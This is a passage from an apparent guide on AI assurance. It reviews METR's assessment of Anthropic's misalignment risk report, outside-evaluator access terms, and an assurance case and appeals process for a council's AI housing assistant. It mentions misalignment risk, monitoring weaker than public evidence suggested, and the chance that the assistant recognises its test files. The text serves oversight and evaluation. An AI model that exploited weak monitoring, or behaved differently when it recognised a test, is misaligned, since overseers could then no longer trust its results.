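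An assessor can accept a conclusion and still find the case for it inadequate. METR did so in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

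How long a conclusion stays justified depends on the reason for accepting it. Good evidence of alignment could still support Anthropic's claim after its models become more capable, but an argument from limited capability would no longer work. Similarly, a council might accept that the housing assistant closes no files wrongly because a caseworker confirms every closure. That conclusion would be sound, but it would no longer be justified once the office stopped the confirmations, even after a long clean record.

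METR (2026) had also judged in May that a section of Anthropic's February report, on the risk from AI automating research and development, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, with an appendix on how its two versions differed. An office should keep a similar record so that readers can see whether each criticism improved the system or only the wording.

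Every such argument is only as sound as the tests behind it. Anthropic has made this point about safety claims, Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company advises developers to compare AI graders with human experts, state the statistical uncertainty, and record the test's settings so that others can repeat it. A council that receives only a score from a vendor should ask for all three.

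### Outside assessors

The organisation that writes an assurance argument usually wants to use the system, so readers have reason to want a second opinion. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic therefore gives outsiders access to the information and has them publish their conclusions. These outsiders should have no equity in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it.

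Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced its own terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first level (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
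| Anthropic, second level | More information | No approval needed. Anthropic can redact, and the assessor can dispute redactions in public |
| Anthropic, third level (METR) | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Similar to the second level |
| OpenAI (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) | An agreed scope for each assessor | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

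Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover.

These terms are better than requiring assessors to get permission to publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies were seeking significant control over what reviewers could say. Even under the new terms, though, each company chooses its own assessors, and a fact it regards as a trade secret may be the one readers need to judge the risk. METR has proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access and redactions.

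A city can solve the first problem more easily than an AI company can. The council's auditor already works separately from the housing office, so the office has no say in who examines it. The council should write METR's proposals into its contract with the developer before it buys the system, because afterwards it will have little bargaining power.

### The housing office's case

The office can now draft its own argument for using the assistant to mark urgent households:

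- *Claim.* The assistant overlooks no more than a quarter of urgent households, whether they applied online or on paper.
- *Evidence.* Caseworkers prepared 300 urgent test files for each group. The assistant missed 60 in each, or 20%, which puts the true rate between about 15% and 25%.
- *Known gaps.* The assistant may have recognised the test files. Real paper files may also leave out illnesses that nobody asked about.
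- *Limits of use.* The claim holds for this version of the model and these instructions, and only after every household has answered the same questions. A caseworker must check every marked file before the office offers anyone a flat.

Writing the case out shows how many urgent households the assistant will miss. With 300 on the list and a miss rate of 20%, it will overlook 60 this year. All 60 will be among the 600 files it leaves unmarked, so checking the marked files will not find them. If a caseworker needs ten minutes for each unmarked file, reading them all would take 100 hours. The council can reasonably decide that finding the 60 households is worth 100 hours, and use the assistant only to choose which files caseworkers read first.

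Different readers need different parts of the case:

| Reader | What the office tells them |
|---|---|
| Applicant | That an AI system drafted the ranking and which caseworker signed it; the facts and rules behind the applicant's place; which changes in circumstances would alter it; how often the assistant overlooks urgent cases; how to appeal |
| Council | The whole case in plain language; the cost of doing without the assistant; who set the rules and how; which results would make the office suspend it |
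| Auditor | All of this, plus the test files, every result including failures, the assistant's instructions and each change to them, the access records, and private interviews with caseworkers and the developer's staff |

The applicant's letter cannot describe other households' illnesses, but it can give the number of households above him that have priority for medical need, for overcrowding or for danger at home, as long as no group is so small that he could guess who is in it. The auditor can check these numbers against the files and report publicly whether they are right.

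An applicant who disagrees with the result needs a way to change it. The appeal could work like this:

1. He appeals by letter, by telephone or in person, and never has to use the assistant. Someone at the office helps him if he finds writing difficult.
2. A caseworker who did not sign the ranking reads his file and decides his priority *before* seeing the assistant's mark or its reasons. Otherwise a fluent paragraph could persuade her too.
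3. She replies within two weeks, with her own reasons. The office keeps two of the forty flats empty until the appeals are over, so that winning one can still lead to a home.
4. If he is still dissatisfied, he can go to a reviewer outside the office who has the power to change his place.
5. When an appeal uncovers a fault, the office searches for the same fault in every other file and corrects those places as well.

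The last step protects people who do not appeal. If one in ten of the 60 overlooked households appealed, the office would hear from six, and the other 54 would depend on what it did with those six cases. Malle and Scheutz observe that blame regulates a robot's behaviour only if the robot can take the blame into account when it next makes a choice. The assistant will not learn from a letter of apology, so someone at the office has to turn each successful appeal into a corrected instruction, a new test file or a narrower job.

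People who distrust the office, or do not know that it made a mistake, seldom complain, so a low number of appeals is not evidence that the ranking is right. The auditor should compare appeals from paper and online applicants. If 400 paper applicants sent 3 appeals and 500 online applicants sent 40, the office should call some of the paper applicants and ask whether they understood the letter.
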